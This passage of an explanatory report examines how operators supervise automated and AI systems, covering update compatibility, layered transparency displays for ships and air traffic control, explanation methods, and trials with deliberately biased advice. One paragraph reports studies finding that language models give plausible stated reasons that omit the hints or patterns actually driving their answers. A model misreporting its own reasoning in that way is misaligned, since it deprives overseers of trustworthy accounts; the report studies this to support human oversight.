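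Instructors also cannot rehearse failures that nobody has found. If testers try a model on 300 cases of one kind and see no errors, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate on such cases is below about 1%. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) A hospital that handles 10,000 such cases a year could therefore still see up to about 100 errors. Training has to prepare operators for these undiscovered errors by teaching them about causes outside the model, such as a missing input, and giving them a routine for comparing the model's output with independent evidence. Reviews of real events can supply further cases for training.

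### When an update changes the system

Training can also become outdated when the system is updated. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of a system can make people's decisions worse. Participants learned when to rely on one version, and the researchers then replaced it with a more accurate one. If the new version made errors in cases where the old one had been reliable, participants kept trusting it in those cases, and the combined performance of person and system could fall.

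Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. The invented figures below show why overall accuracy can hide the problem. An operator has learned to accept the old version's output in 90 cases out of 100, and to decide the other ten herself because the system always gets them wrong. Two possible updates would each raise its accuracy from 90% to 94%.

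| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the 90 cases she accepts | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Right in the 10 cases she decides herself | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Total right, out of 100 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compatibility with the old version | | 85 ÷ 90 = 94% | 90 ÷ 90 = 100% |

After update A, she accepts five wrong outputs where she used to accept none, and she still works out ten cases by hand when only one of them needs it. After update B, her old habits are as safe as before, but she works out four cases herself that she could now leave to the system. She could not learn any of this from an announcement that accuracy had risen by four points.

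Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three real datasets, which covered criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They proposed adding a penalty during training for every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A larger penalty makes the new version more compatible but may reduce its accuracy, and developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. The method often made updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

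An incompatible update with new training may be better than a compatible one if few operators had learned the old boundary, or if the new version corrects a deadly error but introduces several harmless ones. The compatibility score also counts every case equally, so a hospital would need to look at which cases changed. Before the update, it could run both versions on its own recent patients, pick out the cases that only the old version got right, and use them for a short practice session. Staff who have spent a year relying on the old version need that session more than new staff do, because they have habits to unlearn.

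## Showing what the system is doing and what it will do next

A navigator who knows how her ship's collision-avoidance system works still has to find out on the bridge, while there is time to act, whether it has detected a tanker ahead. A button that brings up the system's current plan would help only if she thought to press it, and people seldom ask about something they believe they already know. The officers of the Royal Majesty never asked whether their receiver had lost its satellite signal, because nothing on the main console gave them a reason to.

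A live display lets the operator see what the system is doing and what it will do next without having to ask. If it shows the system's current state and goal, she can see whether they match what she assumed. If it also shows a prediction, she can compare that with what happens next, and a mismatch warns her that something is wrong before the consequences arrive. If it shows how uncertain the predictions are, she knows which to check first. Checking the display regularly keeps her understanding of the situation up to date, provided she can interpret what it shows.

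### One ship's display in three layers

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents a display designed to help someone, perhaps in a control room on shore, supervise a ship that avoids collisions by itself. The display has three layers of detail and adds information to an ordinary radar picture centred on the supervised ship. In the paper's example, another ship is approaching head-on.

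The first layer shows what the system has decided. A line marks the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. The letters GW mean that the plan is for the ship to give way, and a panel lists its current and next actions, including its speed. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. She can judge whether that is the correct side and, a few minutes later, whether the ship is following the line. But she can't tell which vessel the system is avoiding.

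The second layer shows the analysis behind the decision. The approaching ship appears in red because the system has classified it as on a collision course, and another appears in orange because the system accounted for it when planning the turn. Labels give the vessel type and encounter type. The supervisor can check that the system is reacting to the right ship and has not mistaken a crossing for a head-on meeting, which has different rules. An indicator around her own ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre during the next six minutes, so she also knows her options if she takes over.

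The third layer shows the system's inputs. Every object the system has detected gets a green circle and a provisional classification, and a panel shows the condition of the sensors. The supervisor can use this layer to look for objects the system has missed. If she can see a fishing boat on a camera but the display has no circle for it, the planned track does not account for the boat, however sensible the track looks. The other two layers could not reveal this, because they show only what the system worked out from the data it had.

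The system itself works in the opposite order, from inputs to decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues put the decision first because they expected a supervisor to want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and to examine its reasoning only if she needs to. They also thought showing everything at once would probably overload her.

None of the layers shows how sure the system is about where the other ship will go. A designer could add this by widening that ship's predicted track into a fan. If the fan overlapped the planned track, the supervisor would know that a small change of course by the other ship could bring the two ships together, and she could order a larger turn early.

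### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of successive levels of transparency. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles through a computer interface, and for every mission a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels, which followed the scheme of Chen and colleagues. The second level added reasoning, and the third added predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

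According to results quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its recommendations by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. The third level increased correct rejection by another 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%. Participants therefore became better at distinguishing good plans from bad ones, rather than simply more suspicious or more trusting. Their workload and response time did not increase.

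Seeing the agent's reasoning probably helped because participants could compare it with what they knew from other sources. Someone who sees that the agent chose a route for speed, and knows the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden, can tell what is wrong with the plan. But the agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions, so participants had more reason to study the display than operators of a reliable system would.

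*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. A small panel of icons showed information about the robot at four levels of detail, and the researchers tested awareness with questions modelled on SAGAT. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the panel included predictions than when it showed only the robot's current state and reasoning. The effects were modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Workload did not differ between the displays.

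Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement, although it had apparently helped in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. This may be because participants there were choosing between two plans and could act on a doubt about one of them, while those keeping track of the robot had no recommendation to reject.

Van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments on transparency. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, but results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. Transparency appeared promising, with no added mental workload, for people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. The review did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor the system,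 which Bainbridge had thought was the harder job.

The same research programme then tested 34 ship's navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024). The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally made awareness worse, but with a transparent display it did not reduce the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning.

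The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. A short delay may not matter on a ship whose next manoeuvre takes six minutes, but van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with time-critical applications. The experiment is good evidence about understanding, because the navigators' task was to interpret the system's behaviour, but it does not show how often they would have stopped a wrong manoeuvre.

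The benefit of transparency may also depend on the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy when automation acts unseen on individual components of a complex system. For example, a controller might open a valve to hold a tank's level steady without telling the operator, and so hide a leak. They advised caution in assuming the same for automation that behaves more like an agent, as most AI assistants do. The navigators' results are encouraging on this point, but they come from one task.

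### Indicators that operators miss or misread

Mode indicators are the oldest way of showing what a system is doing, and operators often miss them, as the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did. An operator who is wrongly sure of the mode most needs the indicator but sees no reason to check it, so she is especially likely to miss an inconspicuous change. She can miss even a conspicuous one if she is dealing with something else when it happens.

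Böhm, Meier and colleagues tested this in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* with four air traffic controllers and six other specialists at the German Aerospace Center. Each participant looked at a still image of air traffic, heard a tone, and dealt with a request from a simulated "digital controller" on a second screen. They then returned to the first image and tried to find what had changed. They found the change 67% of the time with a request panel modelled on the paper strips that controllers once used for each flight, and 63% of the time with a panel that reproduced the radar picture. They found 88% to 100% of the changes in the scenario with a conflict between aircraft, but only 38% to 56% in a routine rerouting.

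Still images are much easier to stage than live traffic, and ten people are too few to choose between the two panels. The changes also differed between scenarios, so some may have been harder to see. Participants still missed about a third of the changes, even though they were looking for them. They rated the radar-style panel higher and looked back and forth less often when using it. Böhm and colleagues took this as a sign that people understood it better, but it could also mean they spent longer without checking the traffic. Participants wanted the information on their main screen so they would not have to look away to read it.

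An operator may also see an indicator and misread it. On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. One window on the autopilot's control panel displayed either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The figure −3.3 meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while −33 meant 3,300 feet a minute, which at the aircraft's speed was nearly four times as steep. French investigators could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast, but they considered confusion between the two modes among the most likely explanations. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of the rate.

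A confidence figure can be ambiguous in the same way if it is unclear which kind of uncertainty it measures. Giving a figure for each of several recommendations may not help the operator choose between them. The National Academies cite a 1990 study of systems that did this, in which people took longer to decide when the confidence levels were high. One possible reason is that options that all look good are hard to tell apart.

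Operators learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 10 are wrong, and displays a warning whenever its confidence is low. With a sensitive setting, the warning might appear on 9 of the wrong recommendations and 91 of the right ones. Only 9 warnings in 100 would then mark an actual error, and an operator who checked them all would soon be tempted to stop. With a stricter setting, the warning might appear on 5 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones. Half the warnings would then mark an actual error, but the other 5 wrong recommendations would have no warning, and an operator who had come to rely on warnings would be more likely to accept those recommendations.

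Sound can also distract operators. Böhm and colleagues dropped a third design, in which the digital controller communicated mainly by voice, because experts thought it would disturb human controllers' concentration. But participants found a single tone useful for drawing their attention. A designer can reserve sound for changes that require action and mark other changes on the main screen until the operator has dealt with them.

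No setting helps if the system gives wrong answers with high confidence, as it may for an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner. The National Academies called for research on how to alert people when a system is near its limits but cannot detect this itself. Until designers solve that problem, operators need independent evidence, such as the camera image that shows a fishing boat with no circle around it.

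### Does more information cost attention or invite over-reliance?

Critics of transparent displays object that a busy operator has no attention to spare, and studies disagree on whether the displays increase workload. Mercado and colleagues, the squad-robot experiment and the study of 34 navigators all found no increase. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty made their classifications more accurate but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The National Academies also cite a 2019 study in which displaying uncertainty improved how well people took over from an automated system but increased their workload.

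The evidence therefore supports the objection more for displays of uncertainty than for displays of a system's state or plans, and more for time than for effort. The objection may also be stronger in practice, because people in these experiments usually dealt with only one new display. Böhm and colleagues report that in earlier simulations at the German Aerospace Center, a single controller with a set of assistance tools handled up to 80% of a sector's rated traffic, but that the large number of new tools added to the workload, even though each might have passed a test on its own.

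A second objection is that operators will relax when a system appears open about its reasoning. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants trusted the system more when it was more transparent, but they also correctly rejected its advice more often, which is the opposite of over-reliance. The results were less reassuring in a convoy simulation, where participants guided robotic vehicles with advice from an agent called RoboLeader, which gave different amounts of reasoning for its recommendations. In the second of two experiments, reasoning made little difference to complacency when participants already had complete information about their surroundings. When the agent added details that made the situation ambiguous, participants decided faster and performed worse, as if they had stopped trying to interpret the details and followed the advice.

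More information therefore helps when the operator can compare it with something she knows, but it is risky when she can't tell what it implies. Her opinion of the display is a poor guide to whether the information will help her. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports a separate evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Showing uncertainty information appeared to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better when it was shown. A designer who relied on usability ratings might have removed it.

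### A digital air traffic controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried a more ambitious arrangement, in which an AI system acts as the air traffic controller for some aircraft. DLR's four-year LOKI project developed a digital controller called DIRC. According to *Synergies in the Skies* (2025), a conceptual DLR paper, DIRC makes decisions and carries them out without a person's confirmation. It takes over complete flights, while the human controller remains responsible for others in the same airspace.

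In *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (June 2026), DLR announced that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than an airspace sector's current maximum. Another DLR account, *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, puts this at up to 125% of declared capacity and says that European controllers took part and that the traffic was handled "safely and efficiently". It presents the system as a way for one controller to run a sector that normally needs two.

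This result is about capacity. Neither account gives the number of controllers who took part, how often they reached the highest figure, or what they knew about the aircraft under digital control. Suppose a sector is rated for 40 aircraft an hour and the pair handles 50, of which the digital controller takes 25. The human controller then has fewer aircraft than before and may handle them very well while knowing almost nothing about the other 25. An article in *Military & Aerospace Electronics* adds that the system reduced routine workload, but DLR's announcement reports no measurement of workload. The announcement does report that trust depends on clear information about a system's abilities and limits, on training and on gradual introduction, but this finding doesn't show what controllers understood.

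*Synergies in the Skies* explains why the missing measurements matter. If a digital controller handled all conflicts between aircraft, the human could fall out of the loop on that task. Dividing whole flights between them should reduce this risk, because the human still performs every kind of task on her own aircraft. But she may have to take over the others at short notice if the digital controller fails or requests help. The paper also cites research in which controllers working with automation looked at two conflicting aircraft but did not analyse the situation further, so she may see the traffic on her screen without understanding it.

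The paper recommends that the human controller keep enough work to stay engaged, even when the digital controller could handle more. This conflicts with using the system to raise capacity, since the easiest way to fit more aircraft into a sector is to give the extra ones to the digital controller. To find out how much a controller can safely hand over, researchers could freeze the simulation at 100% and at 125% of capacity and ask her where the digital controller's aircraft are, which are about to change course, and which she would need to handle first if it failed.

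## Explaining a particular recommendation in time for it to be used

An air traffic controller may see on her display that an AI assistant recommends turning an aircraft left and still not know whether to agree. An explanation has to help her tell good advice from bad while she still has time to act. Making the advice sound sensible is not enough, because wrong advice can sound sensible too.

### Five forms of explanation

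The most common explanation of a single output is a list of contributing factors. For the sepsis alert about the 70-year-old man, it might show low blood pressure and fast breathing, with a number for how much each raised the estimated risk. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these numbers by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Suppose the program puts the risk at 10% for a typical patient, 30% with this man's blood pressure alone, 20% with his breathing alone, and 60% with both. Blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. Breathing adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The shares add up to the full rise of 50 points, but the doctor can't tell from them that the two signs together raise the estimate by far more than the 30 points they would add separately.

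LIME, another common method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the model behaves near that case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that LIME and SHAP can only approximate a model's real reasoning. For an image, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence on the output.

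The factors behind an alert show an operator which inputs influenced it, which can reveal that it depends on a twelve-hour-old blood test. They don't show whether a patient's blood pressure is falling because of infection or bleeding. They may also have little relevance to the operator's work. Fennedy and colleagues describe a European project, ARTIMATION, that showed air traffic controllers the factors behind a predicted take-off delay as red and green bars. The controllers preferred one of the three methods they saw, but criticised all three because the chosen factors had little operational relevance.

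A program can instead display similar cases, such as five earlier patients with nearly the same readings, three of whom had sepsis. The doctor can judge whether they really resemble her patient. If none does, the training data may contain little that applies to this patient. Similar cases show how the program reached its output only if it did so by comparing patients. Otherwise a separate search selects them, and it may measure similarity differently from the model.

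A contrast, or counterfactual, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a normal blood pressure in the sepsis case. Developers can confirm it by running the model again with the changed value, so it can be exactly true of the model. But many other changes might also have prevented the alert, and the doctor sees only this one.

A confidence figure can help operators decide which outputs to check, but it does not explain the reasons for an output. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated until developers adjust the figures using cases with known answers, and the adjustment may not hold for new kinds of cases.

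Language models can also state reasons in easily read sentences, but they generate these like any other text, so the reasons need not describe how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models of that time then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their plausible explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar test of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages describe earlier systems,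 but an operator still can't tell from the wording alone whether a stated reason was the real one.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Fok argues that a person deciding a single case needs an explanation she can use to check the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. Suppose a language model recommends a dose and quotes the hospital's guideline. A doctor can look up the guideline and confirm the dose, even if the model chose the dose for some other reason and found the quotation afterwards. A faithful heat map may give her nothing to look up. Faithfulness matters more for what she learns about the system. An unfaithful explanation can help her treat this patient but leave her wrongly expecting the model to follow the guideline next time.

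### Trials that included wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with predictions from an AI model, which were systematically biased for three of the six. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

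Without AI, the participants' judgements were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much each kind of prediction changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions, or about a fifth. The interval for that estimate runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm. Participants who saw explanations still did much worse with biased predictions than with none.

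The evidence of bias was visible on the screen because the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician could have discounted the prediction if she recognised that the area coloured on the heat map had nothing to do with the lungs. She would still have had to read the X-ray herself to find the right diagnosis, without help from the heat map.

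Explanations also need to be judged against simpler information. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared them with a plain confidence figure. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. In many earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than its users, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them follow the AI more often, and the AI alone would have scored higher still. This study therefore used cases on which the AI's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, was about the same as that of people working alone.

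On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. People who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. In none of the three tasks did any form of explanation make people significantly more accurate than seeing the recommendation and confidence alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

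Highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy over highlights chosen by LIME, so poor explanations were not the whole problem. On the beer reviews, though, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The confidence figure was hard to improve on because it already indicated fairly well where the AI was wrong. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 with the lowest confidence contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

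Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who rejects the AI's advice must still be able to solve the problem, because a reason to doubt the advice doesn't supply the right answer.

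The evidence from air traffic controllers is less informative about wrong advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the simulations of the MAHALO project, in which showing more of the system's reasoning had no overall effect on how controllers responded. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part. In each of 18 runs, an AI agent advised a new heading to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. The simplest display showed only a line for the advised heading. A fuller one added a diagram that marked in red the headings that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

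The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and in the Italian simulation controllers could alter the advice but had no button to reject it. The explanations also could not save controllers much work, because each controller had already solved both conflicts by hand six times several weeks earlier, and a conflict between two aircraft is routine for people with an average of about 20 years' experience. The simulations therefore don't show whether the red areas on the diagram would help a controller catch a bad heading in heavy traffic.

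Trials with doctors in 2025 and 2026 have used far more capable models, but the best-known comparisons test the effect of advice rather than of the reasons for it. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, accuracy information helped physicians who had AI training. This information resembles a confidence figure from outside the system, so its benefit supports the result with the reviews. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians interviewed difficult virtual patients by voice, with live suggestions from an AI system or with no diagnostic aid. The researchers expected the suggestions to raise accuracy but also to lead physicians to copy more wrong diagnoses from the screen. Such a comparison can measure the harm from wrong suggestions, but not whether giving reasons for the suggestions would reduce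 it.

### Why checking has to be cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that the many disappointing results arose because checking an explanation in earlier experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. If a person has to read a passage to answer a question about it, a written argument that she must compare with the same passage saves her little effort. She may as well answer the question herself or trust the AI, and trusting it is easier. On this view, over-reliance is partly a choice to save effort, so explanations should reduce it when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

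Five studies, with 731 people in all, tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which one was real. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error without solving the maze.

In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The estimated reduction in over-reliance was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), which does not translate directly into percentage points. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, but did not find a clear one. A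 later study in the series replicated the result for the largest mazes.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. People who received the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") had to trace it through the maze one step at a time, and they relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who had no explanation. By contrast, 15 people saw the path turn blue wherever it continued beyond a wall. Between them they saw about 45 wrong suggestions and accepted none.

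The blue line is less encouraging for designers than it seems. To draw it, the computer has to detect that the path crosses a wall, and a computer that can do that could rule out that exit instead of recommending it. In practice, the warning would have to come from a separate check, such as a conventional program that tests whether each heading an AI system recommends would keep aircraft the minimum distance apart. If engineers can build such a program, it should probably also block bad recommendations before they reach the operator.

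Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if the check takes less time than it saves on average. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, measured here in time. The average saving is then *p* × *d* × *L*. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and correcting an accepted error takes an hour. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 3,600, or about 29 seconds. If the operator can check only by redoing the task, which takes 60 seconds, she does better to accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that lets her check it in 10 seconds makes checking worthwhile.

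When an error could kill someone, *L* is so large that almost any check is worth making. But operators act on their own impression of these quantities. Someone who has never seen the system fail may feel that *p* is close to zero, while she notices the effort of checking every time. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as the calculation predicts. A hospital can't raise the stakes of a diagnosis, which are already high, so it has more to gain from making checks quicker.

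Fok generalises the point by comparing useful explanations with the certificates that computer scientists use for certain hard problems. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbours share one may take a very long time, but a finished colouring can be checked by looking at each border. Fok lists 29 tests of explanations. In the five where people could verify the answer in this way, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three they did better, but they also did so without the explanations.

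The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia game, is also open to question, because an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed it among studies in which the AI would have done better alone. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and observed the effect.

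Some operators' tasks resemble the large maze. A power-grid engineer may take a long time to find a combination of switches that relieves an overloaded line, but she can test a proposed combination in a simulation fairly quickly. A controller can compare a heading with the projected paths of nearby aircraft more easily than she can search every heading and altitude. A diagnosis is harder to check because a doctor may have no quick way to confirm that a patient has sepsis until laboratory results arrive. An explanation can still let her verify part of the recommendation, such as whether the blood pressure reading is real. Fok accepts that verification is a matter of degree.

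A successful check confirms only what the explanation contains. The highlighted path proves that an exit is real only if the picture of the maze is correct. If the check fails because the path crosses a wall, the person knows that the AI has not found a route to that exit, but she still has to find the right exit herself.

### When to explain

EASA's *Concept Paper*, which introduced latent explainability, also sets out the agency's expectations for explanations during operation. Developers should first decide how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to the user's task. The explanation should be clear and unambiguous, relevant, valid, suitably detailed and well timed, and the user should be able to ask for more. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. This is close to Fok's test, although EASA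 does not require the explanation to save effort.

A relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the features of the situation it took into account, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. EASA's example for sources is that two pilots discussing the weather need to know whether they are looking at the same forecast. If a diversion assistant bases a recommendation on an hour-old weather report and shows the report's source and time, the pilot can read them in a second and know what to check.

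Two of EASA's attributes are weaker than the rest. Its guidance suggests ways to meet most of the objectives but offers none alongside the requirement that explanations be valid, which is the hardest to demonstrate when the explanation is a language model's stated reasons. EASA also lets the level of detail depend on trust, because users who trust a system may accept less detail and those who doubt it may ask for more. This reflects what users want, but a designer who followed it would give the least information to the operators most likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

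EASA divides explanations by when users receive them. Before a system acts, users should receive information about anything that will affect how they conduct the operation. For example, the crew should know before an AI system lowers an aircraft's wheels, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. Advance notice also prevents the crew from being startled. While the system is deciding or acting, it should provide information about anything with long-term consequences, such as a change of strategy. Afterwards, it can provide information that users request or that designers deliberately postponed, and explanations meant to update users' understanding of the situation.

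EASA's advice on when to explain is awkward to apply in an emergency. EASA advises that the more short-term and tactical information is, the more it should be given before the action. But it also sees no need for, or benefit from, a real-time explanation when time is critical. Both recommendations apply to a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, which is tactical and urgent. They are compatible if the crew hears what the aircraft is about to do and learns most of the reasons later.

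Two driving-simulator studies, both from before the current generation of AI, compared telling drivers what the car was doing with telling them why. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) gave drivers spoken messages just before a car braked automatically. Messages about the action alone, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Messages about the reason alone, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and drivers preferred them. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience. The reason probably helped more than the action because drivers could feel the car slowing down but might not have seen the obstacle.

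*Look Who's Talking Now!* (Du et al., 2019) varied the timing of explanations. Each of 32 people rode in a simulated automated vehicle that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all, or explained them and then asked for approval. Explanations before the action were associated with more trust in the vehicle and a stronger preference for it, but the conditions did not differ in anxiety or mental workload. Neither study measured whether drivers could recognise a wrong action, and greater trust does not make a passenger safer when the action being explained is a mistake.

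A recent prototype applies timing to an airport tower. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for controllers at Alicante in Spain, which suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. They gave each level of explanation a limit on the time it should take to absorb:

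| Level | What the controller sees | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new sequence and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for use after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

For the second level, the designers considered several wordings and chose the simplest, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. A controller can check this against what she sees from the tower. If the time shown is two minutes away and the aircraft has not left its stand, something is wrong. The expected time comes from the calculation that sets the sequence, so it reflects that calculation accurately, but it does not explain the arrival estimates used in it, which come from a separate machine-learned model.

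The limits are design targets, not measured reading times. Venditti and colleagues had tested simple prototypes with controllers and removed levels they found unnecessary, but had not yet completed the final trial with a realistic version. Their approach still lets designers test their assumptions. For example, if controllers take 20 seconds to absorb a second-level explanation, it is too long.

### An explanation with a minute to spare

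Suppose an assistant warns an air traffic controller 120 seconds before two aircraft will come too close, and recommends turning one of them left. Acting on the advice takes 60 seconds, because she must give the instruction, the pilot must repeat it and respond, and the aircraft must turn far enough. That leaves her 60 seconds to decide whether to follow the advice.

The assistant gives a 150-word explanation. People typically read this kind of text at 200 to 250 words a minute, so she needs 36 to 45 seconds to read it. That leaves 15 to 24 seconds to look at the radar, judge whether the advice is right and think of an alternative if it isn't. A computer voice reading it aloud at 150 words a minute would take the whole minute. These figures assume that nobody calls her on the radio while she reads.

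| Explanation | Reading time | Time left to check and decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 11 words | About 3 seconds | About 57 seconds |
| 50 words | 12 to 15 seconds | 45 to 48 seconds |
| 150 words | 36 to 45 seconds | 15 to 24 seconds |

Whether the long explanation is worth reading depends on how much checking it saves. If the controller could check the advice from the radar alone in 40 seconds, she would finish with 20 seconds to spare. To finish as early after reading the 150-word version at the faster speed, she would have to complete the rest of the check in about 4 seconds. At the slower speed, she would finish later even if the text left nothing to check. Even an accurate, relevant and clearly written explanation might make her more likely to accept the advice without checking it.

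Now suppose the display highlights one more aircraft on the radar and shows the words "The left turn avoids a third aircraft climbing from the south." She reads this in about 3 seconds. If she needs another 10 to confirm that the aircraft is there and that a left turn stays clear of it, she has 47 seconds left. If the aircraft is actually descending, she has caught the error and has time to work out a different instruction.

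An earlier warning would give her time to read more. With 180 seconds' warning, she would have two minutes to decide and could read all 150 words with at least 75 seconds left. But predictions further ahead are less certain, so the assistant would also raise more false alarms, each with its own explanation to read. Designers can shorten the explanation more easily than they can make the warning earlier.

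## What review after an event provides

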